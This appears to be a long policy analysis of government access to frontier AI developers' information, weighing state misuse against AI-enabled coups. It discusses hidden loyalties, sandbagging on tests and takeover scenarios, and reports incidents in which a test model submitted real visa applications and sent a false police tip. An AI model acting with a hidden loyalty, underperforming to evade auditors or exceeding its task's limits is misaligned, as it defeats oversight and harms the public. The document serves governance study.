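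An agency could analyze people's messages with an ordinary commercial model, so privileged information would add little. Because getting the messages is harder, early access would matter more if a model could break into phones or decrypt stored traffic. NSA rules generally require a court order to target an American, but Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence agencies, lets the NSA share technical knowledge with other federal agencies. A technique developed for use abroad could therefore reach domestic police.

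Agencies can also buy data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a person's location records. Agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't apply to data that anyone can buy. In December 2023 the NSA confirmed to Senator Wyden that it bought, without a warrant, records of Americans' internet connections, though not the content of their messages. The House passed a bill in April 2024 to restrict such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

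AI makes purchased data more revealing. One broker may sell anonymous location records and another a list of home addresses. A model could match the two, then add social media posts to guess each person's religion or politics. Each purchase might be lawful, even though a judge would probably refuse a request for the finished profile. This gap in the law was part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance terms.

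Conversations with chatbots can be even more revealing, but the law protects them better. The main federal statute on stored messages dates from 1986, and courts have not fully settled how it applies to AI chats. In practice, investigators usually need the following:

| Information | Usual requirement |
|---|---|
| Text of a user's chats | A warrant from a judge |
| Name, payment details and login times | A subpoena |
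| Other account records | A court order with a lower standard than a warrant |
| Data that a broker sells | Payment and compliance with agency rules |

In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for information about a ChatGPT user based on the user's prompts. The warrant was ordinary police work in a child-abuse investigation. Oversight could weaken this safeguard, because a developer waiting for officials to clear its next model might hand over records without insisting on a warrant. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, if it covers the developer, generally forbids giving chats to the government voluntarily, except in emergencies. There is no public evidence that testers or regulators have asked for records this way.

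### Journalists, opponents and elections

The NSA has turned its foreign-intelligence tools against domestic critics before. Between 1967 and 1973, in a program called MINARET, it searched international communications for the names of more than a thousand Americans, including Martin Luther King Jr., two newspaper columnists and two senators. Congress responded with the 1978 law that created the secret surveillance court, but the court's rules did not prevent the later abuse of Section 702 data.

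The government has more recently used AI to monitor political speech, according to press reports. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for posts that appeared to support Hamas, so that it could revoke the students' visas. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that officials had unlawfully targeted noncitizen students and academics for deportation because of their pro-Palestinian speech. Better models would make this kind of targeting easier, although neither case depended on secrets from AI developers.

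Journalists have some extra protection under a 1980 law that limits police searches for their unpublished work, with exceptions for some suspected crimes. But Justice Department rules that restricted subpoenas for reporters' records were only internal policy, and Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew them in April 2025. In a hypothetical case, an official who learned from a developer's incident report that a reporter had used a model to analyze leaked files could misuse that report to find the reporter's source.

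Fears about elections are also mostly hypothetical. Officials might use an unreleased model to write persuasive messages tailored to each voter, or press a developer to make a popular chatbot favor the president. Federal law bans intelligence agencies from covert action meant to influence American politics or public opinion. The Hatch Act bars most federal employees from using their positions to affect an election, but it exempts the president and vice president.

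Congress has partly addressed the problem of slanted models. Section 6603 of the 2026 defense act denies intelligence agencies authority over changes to models for viewpoint bias, according to the summary in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*. But the section concerns publicly available models that agencies run in classified systems, not the chatbots voters use. In July 2025, President Trump had already used government purchasing to influence models' political content by ordering agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of "ideological neutrality". A company that sells the same model to the government and the public might change it for everyone to keep its contracts.

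## Weighing state misuse against unchecked power in AI companies

Keeping governments ignorant of frontier AI would stop them from misusing information about it, but then nobody outside the developers could tell whether a few executives were gaining power that courts, voters and rival companies could no longer check. Supporters of government visibility into AI companies want to reduce that danger, so the case for visibility depends on whether it prevents more harm than it causes.

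### How a few people could seize power with AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the danger from AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. AI was far from this when the paper was published. Models such as Mythos have since become very good at hacking, but no country has yet replaced its army or civil service with AI.

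Even dictators depend on other people. A general who plans a coup has to persuade soldiers to join, and a president who wants to jail opponents needs police officers and prosecutors to cooperate. Any of them can refuse, resign or warn the public, but advanced AI could remove this check.

One way a leader could gain unchecked power is to replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader, and this might be done openly. In a hypothetical scenario, a country facing a military threat buys robots to replace its soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots later carry out an illegal order. Something similar could happen inside a company if managers rejected ethical limits on AI systems working as engineers because the limits slowed the work down.

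An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, meaning it appears to serve its users but secretly works for someone else. Researchers have already trained simple models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Once AI does most of a company's research, the chief executive could order the AI workforce to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors without help from any human engineer. If the army later bought weapons these models had designed, the executive might be able to take control of the weapons.

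A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and some employees can use versions with few safeguards. Forethought expects rising costs to leave fewer leading developers, and automation to leave fewer researchers who need access to the best models. The people who still had access could use the models to hack military systems, design weapons in secret or plan a political takeover. They might not have to defeat a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters stopped other forces from intervening.

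Forethought calls the overall risk "alarmingly high", but its argument depends on several uncertain steps. AI has to become much more capable, important institutions have to rely on it, and the people who could stop a plot have to miss it or fail to act. Visibility would mainly help with the last step.

### What visibility could expose

The information that would reveal a plot is often information that officials could misuse.

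| Danger | Information that would help expose it | How officials could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| AI staff loyal to one leader | Rules for the AI's behavior; records of who uses it and for what | Learn which projects and people matter most to the company |
| Hidden loyalties | The model's internals, training data and code | Copy the developer's methods or prepare a takeover |
| Exclusive access | Test results for internal models; use of computing power | Time a threat, or demand the same access for themselves |

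An AI workforce loyal to one leader would leave traces in ordinary company records. Developers write documents, often called model specs, that describe how a model should behave. A spec that put the chief executive's orders above the law would be an obvious warning sign. So would usage records showing that one executive had taken a large share of the company's computing power for a project few employees knew about. Inspectors could read both the spec and the records without a copy of the model.

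Hidden loyalties are much harder to find. A secretly loyal model would behave well in ordinary tests, so auditors would have to examine its internal workings and training data. Forethought thinks they should ideally also see the training code and a detailed history of changes to it. But this access would give them most of what a competitor, or a government planning a takeover, would want to know. Even with it, auditors whose AI is weaker than the developer's might miss the loyalty.

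Outsiders can detect exclusive access only if they know about models the developer has not released and may never release. Tests that begin a few weeks before a public launch would miss a model that executives kept for themselves. When Forethought published its analysis, no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do. California's SB 53 now requires summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but these are less informative than test results. A secretly loyal model could also underperform on purpose when outsiders tested it.

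Evidence is useful only if the people who see it are willing to act. Forethought therefore recommends sharing information with many employees, executive-branch officials, legislators from all major parties, and independent experts. It also recommends publishing as much as safety allows. If only one agency received the information, its leaders could ignore the warning or use the information themselves.

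### The same danger inside government

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list heads of state and military officials, along with the leaders of AI companies, among the people most likely to use AI to seize power. In one of their scenarios, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI development under a new agency, and gains exclusive personal access to its AI. He uses it to win elections, monitor citizens and bring selective lawsuits against opponents. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, claims emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

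The same analysis therefore supports both giving governments more information about companies and strictly limiting what officials may do with it. Pre-release access is a particular concern because it could give officials an exclusive capability of their own.

The two dangers differ in several ways.

| | Company leaders | Government officials |
|---|---|---|
| Existing power | Models, computers and money, but no army | Army, police, courts and taxes |
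| Legal checks | Criminal law, regulators, directors, shareholders | Constitution, courts, legislature, elections |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements | Classification, with criminal penalties for leaks |
| Reversibility | Governments can intervene while they are stronger | Voters can remove officials while elections are fair |

Government officials start with much more power than AI executives. An executive who wanted to rule a country would have to build an armed force in secret, hack an existing one or sell the army compromised weapons. A president already commands the armed forces and could do great harm with less advanced AI. But someone with that much power may gain little from a developer's secrets, so letting the government see them could add only slightly to the danger.

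Legal checks are also weaker against a president than against a company executive. Executives can go to prison for crimes they commit at work. But in *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Courts can still block a president's policies, as they did when Truman seized the steel mills. The law has gaps for executives too. Forethought points out that putting a secret loyalty into an AI system may not be illegal.

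It is less clear whether governments or AI companies are more secretive. An official who reveals classified plans risks prison, a harsher penalty than the lawsuit an employee risks for revealing a company's plans. But inspectors general and congressional committees oversee federal agencies, and internal auditors found most of the FBI's improper searches. A private developer may have no comparable outsider with a right to inspect it.

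Most abuses short of a takeover are reversible. The Commerce Department withdrew its June 2026 directive against Anthropic after 18 days, and a government can fine or break up a company that becomes too powerful. A successful AI-enabled coup by government officials or an AI company might be permanent, because its leaders would no longer need human supporters who could later turn against them.

There is much more historical evidence of officials abusing power than of AI executives doing so. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and the misuse of tax files under Nixon shows how officials can exploit confidential records even in a stable democracy. No company has used AI to take over a country, but this is only weak reassurance because the AI that would make it possible is so new.

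### Collusion and a single government project

Government visibility into AI companies protects the public best when officials and executives have different interests. If they are working together, a warning may go to the same officials it is about. An executive could offer a president secretly loyal AI systems in return for protection from competitors and a pardon for any federal crimes. The company would supply the technical lead that the president lacks, and the president would supply legal authority and an army.

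Officials and developers have become closer in some ways. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the plan for the administration's new AI task force, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. OpenAI has discussed giving the government shares, and staff at the Commerce Department's testing center report informally to a White House office. None of this is evidence of collusion, and Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon shows that the two sides can also have sharply opposed interests. But close relationships are a reason to give information to legislators from the opposition party, who would gain most from exposing any collusion.

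A single government-run AI project would combine the two kinds of power by design. A congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, and such a project could have benefits. Developers would no longer race one another, and the government could spend more on safety and better protect the models from foreign theft.

Forethought still advises against centralizing development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. When several developers have similarly capable AI, each company's AI can help check the others' for hidden loyalties. A single project far ahead of everyone else would have to audit itself, possibly using AI that was already compromised. Without competitors, it would also have less reason to share its best models. The government and military would depend on one supplier, so one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect all their systems.

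State ownership would not even guarantee that elected officials stayed in control. In another scenario, the plotter is a scientist the government appoints to run its AI project. He replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him, and the same hidden loyalty spreads to the army's drones and tanks. Robots surround the White House when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict.

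If a government centralizes AI development, Forethought recommends that it partner with private companies rather than nationalize them, that several organizations sell access to the models, and that courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries provide oversight. It may be better to keep developers independent and let the government see what each one is doing, because officials would then have less reason to merge them.

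### A break-even calculation

Suppose there is a 2% chance over the next decade that company leaders will use AI to seize power, and that government visibility into AI companies would prevent 40% of those takeovers. Visibility would then reduce the risk by 0.40 × 2 = 0.8 percentage points. If a takeover by officials would be equally bad, visibility is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of one by less than 0.8 points. An increase of 0.3 points, for example, would still lower the total risk of a takeover by 0.5 points. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable estimates of the real ones.

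The break-even point changes if one kind of takeover would be worse than the other. If a takeover by officials were twice as bad, each added point of state risk would count double, and the break-even point would fall to 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4 points. If it were half as bad, the break-even point would rise to 1.6 points. People who agree about the probabilities may therefore still disagree about visibility because they differ on which outcome they fear more.

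Most government misuse would be far less serious than a takeover. If coercing a developer were a thousandth as bad, and visibility raised the chance of coercion by 10 percentage points, the added harm would equal that of a 0.01-point rise in the chance of a takeover. This comparison favors visibility, but it may understate the harm of small abuses. Officials who repeatedly coerce developers could frighten them into silence and make a later takeover easier.

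Collusion also reduces the benefit of visibility. Suppose a quarter of the original 2% risk comes from plots in which the officials who receive the information help executives. Visibility would not prevent those plots, so it would prevent 40% of the remaining 1.5%, or 0.6 points. If a takeover by officials were also twice as bad as one by executives, visibility would be worthwhile only if it added less than 0.3 points of state risk. Regular private meetings between inspectors and executives might also add risk by creating new opportunities for collusion.

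The calculation includes only takeovers. Visibility can also help governments prevent accidents, cyberattacks and biological attacks, and those benefits could justify some additional risk of misuse.

### Why fear of misuse reduces disclosure

The 40% figure depends on what developers are willing to share. If they expected officials to misuse their information and withheld some of it, visibility might prevent only 25% of private takeovers, and its benefit would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 points. Misuse would then both increase the danger from the state and weaken protection against the companies.

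Officials would also have more trouble telling which companies to investigate, because a refusal to share test results could come from an honest developer that distrusted them or from executives who were hiding a plot.

Detailed incident reports create a similar problem even if officials behave properly. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may explain what failed, which safeguards fell short and what engineers knew at the time. Other developers could use it to prevent the next accident, but plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors could use it as evidence against the company.

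Developers still have reasons to report incidents. Victims may discover an incident themselves, and a company that hid it would then look worse. Some laws require reports. A company about to sell shares, as Anthropic was in October 2026, could also face legal trouble for hiding serious problems from investors.

### The October 2026 reporting demands

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had hacked its systems. That week, Anthropic also disclosed that a model had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company discovered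 the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump created in late September, responded on 9 October by demanding that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders told Curi, Caputo and Fried in a statement (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). They said they would not tolerate delays but specified no penalty. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

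A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael in charge of designing the reporting process, according to Hoefer. Earlier that year, Michael had written the Pentagon's case for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic had reason to worry about how he might use its reports. Another co-chair of the task force, Andrew Ferguson, also led the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court over unsafe or deceptive products. A developer reporting an incident might be giving evidence to an official whose agency could later sue it.

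The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's controls without anyone telling it to. The guidance also covers near misses. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and investigate causes. Reports on these incidents would be valuable for safety, but they would also give the NSA detailed information about developers' weaknesses.

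In mid-October the administration was embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). It softened this approach on 12 November, when task force officials recommended that agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). An unnamed official said that the old standards for acting against companies could discourage information sharing. The official added that the task force wanted agencies to limit liability for at least 12 months, according to *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

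This reversal is evidence that officials thought threats could discourage reporting, but it does not prove that any developer had reported less. Anthropic made its disclosures before the October demand, so the demand cannot explain them. Axios found that AI companies had been publishing more accounts of misbehaving models in the preceding weeks, and there is no public example of a developer withholding an incident because of what the task force said.

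The episode also concerns fear of punishment more than fear of misuse. Using an incident report to enforce a safety law is not necessarily misuse, but using it to pressure Anthropic over military contract terms would be. Fear of either could make a developer cautious, but limits on liability would address only the fear of enforcement.

Companies can still withhold a lot of information. Officials in California said that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The public has learned of recent incidents only because developers, independent researchers, government testers or companies breached by AI agents revealed them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that at the end of November, companies still decided what to report, when and how.

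Researchers could test the effect on disclosure by comparing the incidents companies report with those that victims and outside investigators find. If the share reported by companies fell after a threat or an abuse by officials, that would support the argument. For now, developers are getting mixed signals. Three weeks after the task force recommended easing liability, the Justice Department said it would "investigate and prosecute" AI misconduct (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

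### Critics of government control

Adam Thierer of R Street thinks government control of AI would replace competition with political favoritism. Companies would spend more effort pleasing officials, who would protect existing companies from new ones. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to deal with such problems at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that only abolishing the agency would fix them. Thierer also fears for free speech, since officials with influence over a chatbot's developer could pressure it to change what the chatbot tells people.

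Thierer mainly objects to government ownership and central control, not to government visibility into AI companies. He accepts broad taxes and generally applicable regulations as better ways to deal with the risks. But his argument relies heavily on competition, which protects the public from powerful companies only while several developers remain close to the frontier. If Forethought is right that their number will shrink, his approach will offer less protection against a plot inside the leading company.

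Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, objects more directly to compulsory review before release. A developer earns nothing from a model until officials approve it, so officials can demand concessions. Loesel worries that an administration might start with questions about protections against cyberattacks and move on to asking why a model disagrees with its policies. Chinese regulators first required companies to register their algorithms, and later withheld approval from AI models until they were satisfied with the models' ideology.

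Loesel, writing in May 2026, prefers voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's center. The June directive against Anthropic weakened the distinction between voluntary and mandatory testing, because it gave developers reason to fear refusing even a voluntary request.

### Insight with and without a veto

OpenAI wants the government to have a legal right to test frontier models but no power to stop their release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Commerce Department's center evaluate the most capable models before launch and recommend safeguards. Developers would publish the findings and explain their response, but would make the final decision. If the center missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

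The proposal would deny officials the leverage that worries Loesel. It would also let a developer release a model that testers considered dangerous, if the developer would accept the bad publicity and legal risk. OpenAI benefits commercially from keeping that choice, which is in tension with its statement that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one company.

OpenAI also supports regular outside assessments of powerful internal models and of how much AI is speeding up AI development. These assessments could reveal more about a possible private takeover than pre-launch tests, because executives could begin building hidden loyalties into models the public never sees.

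Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023, also favors government insight into AI companies. In Senate testimony in September 2024, she supported disclosure requirements, outside audits and whistleblower protections, none of which requires giving officials a veto.

Anthropic would accept a narrow veto. Its draft bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). These limits would make the veto harder for the government to abuse. But the veto might not cover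 a model that was secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive, because that model would be obeying its developer.

Advocates of stronger federal powers argue that inspectors who find a serious danger must be able to stop it. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license advanced AI models, much as new medicines need approval before sale. Senators called for AI rules again in September 2026, after warnings from Anthropic researchers, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also suggest that regulators could require approval for certain dangerous developments, and that contracts could let both companies and governments veto them, so that a government could stop a dangerous company project and a company could refuse to help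 with a coup.

A veto can prevent more private takeovers than visibility alone and still make the public less safe. Suppose that visibility alone reduces private risk by 0.8 points and adds 0.3 points of state risk, for a net benefit of 0.5 points. Adding a veto might increase the reduction in private risk to 1.2 points, because officials could act on what they found. If it also raised the added state risk to 0.9 points, the net benefit would fall to 0.3 points. Since the veto reduces private risk by only 0.4 points more than visibility alone, it would be worth having only if it added less than 0.4 points of state risk. Its value therefore depends on how narrowly Congress defines it and who can overrule the officials using it.

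## Safeguards and how well they would work

Letting governments learn AI developers' secrets is safer if officials can't use them however they like. Legal limits, independent testers, outside scrutiny and cryptography could all help, but each prevents only some forms of misuse, and most make it harder for governments to respond to real dangers.

### Limits on use

A confidentiality rule stops officials from sharing information with outsiders, and a use limitation also stops them from using it for a new purpose themselves. Confidentiality alone would not prevent the most serious kinds of misuse, because an agency could use a developer's test results to plan a takeover or a cyberattack without telling anyone outside the government.

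The Trade Secrets Act already covers AI developers' secrets, but it restricts only their disclosure. An official would commit a crime by giving a developer's training methods to a rival, but not by using them to decide which developer to threaten. The act also allows any disclosure that another law authorizes, which can include an agency's own regulations.

Tax law is stricter. After the abuses of the Nixon years, Congress rewrote Section 6103 of the tax code in 1976 to make returns confidential unless a listed exception applies. Investigators of crimes unrelated to tax generally need a judge's order to see a return. An official who illegally discloses one can go to prison for up to five years, and the taxpayer can sue the government for damages. A 1998 law also bars the president, the vice president and their staff from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. A similar rule for AI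 could stop the White House from asking testers to delay a particular developer's model.

Even these rules can fail. In August 2025 the IRS gave immigration authorities the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers, relying on an exception for criminal investigations. A federal judge ruled in November that the transfer was unlawful, but by then the authorities had held the addresses for three months.

Census law has the clearest use limitation. Title 13 of the US Code lets the Census Bureau use people's and companies' answers only for statistics, and other agencies may not see them. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission could demand the copies of census forms that a company had kept in its own files. Congress protected those copies the next year. A law protecting AI incident reports would also have to cover developers' own copies,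 or another agency could subpoena them. But AI oversight can't adopt the census rule in full, because officials couldn't act to stop a dangerous model if they could use the reports only for statistics.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects security information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA. Without the company's written consent, officials may use it for few purposes other than protecting infrastructure, investigating crimes and informing Congress. The act could cover a developer's warning that its model had found a flaw in power-station software, if the developer sent the warning to CISA and asked for protection. It probably would not cover tests by CAISI or the NSA, which belong to other departments.

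In aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their mistakes to a system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds but NASA runs, because pilots were reluctant to confide in the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the FAA may not use them to punish the people who filed them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. AI developers might likewise be more candid with a neutral body. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so readers could often guess which one had filed an anonymous report.

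| Law or program | Does it limit use? | Does it cover AI information today? | Main weakness for AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | No, only disclosure | Yes | Companies can't sue under it |
| Section 6103 | Yes, with exceptions | Only developers' tax records | Officials can stretch an exception |
| Title 13 | Yes, to statistics | Only answers to census surveys | Would prevent action against a dangerous model |
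| Critical Infrastructure Information Act | Mostly | Some warnings sent to Homeland Security | Probably excludes tests by CAISSI and the NSA |
| Aviation reporting | Yes, for punishment | No | Too few developers for anonymity |

Any limit on how the government uses most test results has to come from its agreement with the developer or from the requirements officials write under the June 2026 order. A statute could limit use more effectively by naming a narrow purpose and letting developers sue when officials use the results for anything else, though developers would first have to find out about the misuse.

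Limits on use can also be dangerous. Before the September 2001 attacks, rules known as "the wall" restricted how the FBI's intelligence staff shared information with criminal investigators. In late August 2001, FBI headquarters told a criminal investigator that he could not join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the hijackers two weeks later. The 9/11 Commission found that officials had misunderstood the rules. AI testers who discover an unexpected danger would need an emergency exception simple enough to use correctly under pressure. To keep officials from abusing it, the law could require them to record each use and justify it to a court or committee within days.

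### The independence of the testing body

CAISI is poorly placed to refuse an improper request for information or to publish a finding that the White House would rather suppress, both of which an independent testing body could do. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also been acting director. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

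In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarizes. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the center's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI.

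The Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI officials had been reporting informally to a White House office at the administration's request. It cited two anonymous former officials. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but said President Trump had established his Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks.

The administration's explanation is plausible, since several agencies share responsibility for reviewing models and could give a company conflicting instructions. ABC News notes that some people also think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress its findings for political reasons or to please the industry. There is no public evidence that they have done so, but the halt in publishing makes it harder to find out.

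Congress has considered giving the center more money without much more independence. A draft bill from June 2026 would raise its funding to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, but the commerce secretary would appoint its director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put an under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of federal oversight, but it creates that post only in its list of definitions, with no fixed term or protection against dismissal. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* mainly criticizes the new office's weakness.

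A court might strike down a law that protects the center's director from dismissal. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down such protection for the single director of a powerful agency. The protection would be easier to defend if the center only tested models than if it could also punish companies. Congress would take less legal risk by requiring the center to publish its results on a schedule and record every request from the White House. These requirements would give testers a legal reason to refuse a private request to withhold a result.

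An independent agency may respond more slowly in an emergency, which would weaken security. Without political support, it may also depend more on the companies it tests.

### More than one recipient

Officials find it harder to misuse information, or to ignore a warning, if people they don't control have the same information. But each new recipient may also leak it. To use invented figures, suppose each recipient has a 50% chance of noticing an abuse and acting on it, and a 2% chance of leaking a secret. With three independent recipients, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. With ten, the chances are about 99.9% and 18%. The seven extra recipients add about 12 percentage points to both chances, so a few well-chosen recipients provide most of the benefit. The benefit would be smaller if every recipient relied on the same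 agency's summary.

Opposition legislators would gain most from exposing misuse, and they can reveal secrets in debate without being prosecuted because the Constitution protects what members of Congress say there. Senator Mike Gravel relied on this protection in 1971 when he read from the classified Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. Congress could reduce the risk of leaks by sending the most sensitive details only to a small committee with members from both parties.

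States are useful recipients of this information because the president can't dismiss their officials. Different reporting rules can also catch different problems. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June federal draft with the California and New York laws. The draft would cover some incidents that caused no harm, but not cases in which a model deceives its developer. But states are less protected against foreign spies than the NSA is, and a governor could misuse a developer's secrets too.

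The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked states from imposing new reporting duties on developers, but would have let state attorneys general ask for copies of federal reports. States would then have depended on the Commerce Department for much of their information. The November revision does not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

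Outside evaluators could inspect a developer's secrets and give the government only their conclusions. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to require independent audits. The administration's Super Intelligence Force has also given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

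Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license the evaluators of the largest developers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation prefers this to writing technical standards into law, because evaluators can change their methods as models improve. The bill requires evaluators to be independent of the AI industry but not of the government, which could revoke their licenses. The under secretary and the attorney general could also demand the full assessment and all its supporting materials, so an evaluator would do little to keep a developer's secrets from officials who wanted them.

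Anthropic's draft bill would leave evaluators unlicensed and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, expects evaluators to compete to offer developers the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

Employees can reveal problems that formal reports omit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Debates about AI whistleblowers mostly concern company staff, but a tester or intelligence officer is more likely to expose misuse by the government. That person would need a protected way to reach an inspector general or a congressional committee, especially if the evidence is classified.

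### Publication, thresholds and access logs

Public disclosure makes favoritism harder to hide. If the government published the dates of each review and any limits officials requested, researchers could look for patterns of delay that outsiders can't see today. Officials could wait until after a model's launch to publish, which would keep unreleased products secret. Foreign spies could still infer from the dates alone which models had worried testers, although a long delay in publication would reduce that risk.

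The July FRONTIER Act would require the commerce secretary to publish final emergency orders against a developer, with redactions for secrets. It would not require publication of the provisional orders that come first. Congress would receive a copy of either kind within three days.

Published thresholds make it harder to single out a company. The same bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the largest developers by their revenue and spending. An official can't easily adjust those numbers to exclude a friend, and the Commerce Department could raise them only through a public rulemaking, with at least 180 days' notice. But a developer could build a dangerous model with just under 10^26 operations, and the department would have no power to lower the threshold in response.

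Access logs record who opened a report or used a model, when, and for what stated reason. They work best against an official who looks up a rival's results without a good reason, or an analyst who sends a model unauthorized hacking tasks. They can't detect a private tip-off or track a copied model. Another body should hold a copy of the logs, and testers should be unable to search the same data without being logged. The FBI's filtering tool was flawed because it allowed such unlogged searches. The logs also need protection, because a foreign spy could learn from them which systems the NSA was testing a model against.

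### Verifying a claim without revealing the secret

A developer may be able to prove facts about a model without handing over the model. In one design, a secure chip computes a short fingerprint of the model's weights. Any change to the weights would change the fingerprint, but nobody could reconstruct the weights from it. The chip then runs an agreed test and signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the score. An inspector can check the signature and later confirm that the model on sale has the same fingerprint.

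*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how chips might produce reliable reports on how much computing power, what data and which techniques a developer used to train a model. Outside auditors could run sophisticated tests without direct access to the model's weights.

This would help most against hostile use, because a government that never receives a copy of the model can't use it to attack a foreign network. It would also keep some of a developer's methods from officials planning a takeover. But it would do less to prevent threats or favoritism, since a test score is itself privileged information. An official who sees a very high score learns that a valuable model is coming. The chip could report only whether the model passed, but defenders would then learn less about what to fix.

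The technology also has serious gaps. Chips would have to resist tampering by well-funded attackers, including governments, and researchers are still working on how to do this without leaking companies' secrets. A signed score also covers only the dangers the test was designed to detect, which may not include a hidden loyalty.

Some versions could increase a government's power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* discusses chips that work only with a valid license, which could be used in riskier situations or for less trusted companies. If the government issued the licenses, it could shut down a developer by refusing to renew them. According to the paper, rules on how outsiders may access and act on information would be necessary even with this technology, so it can only supplement a use limitation.

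### Informal vetting and formal licensing

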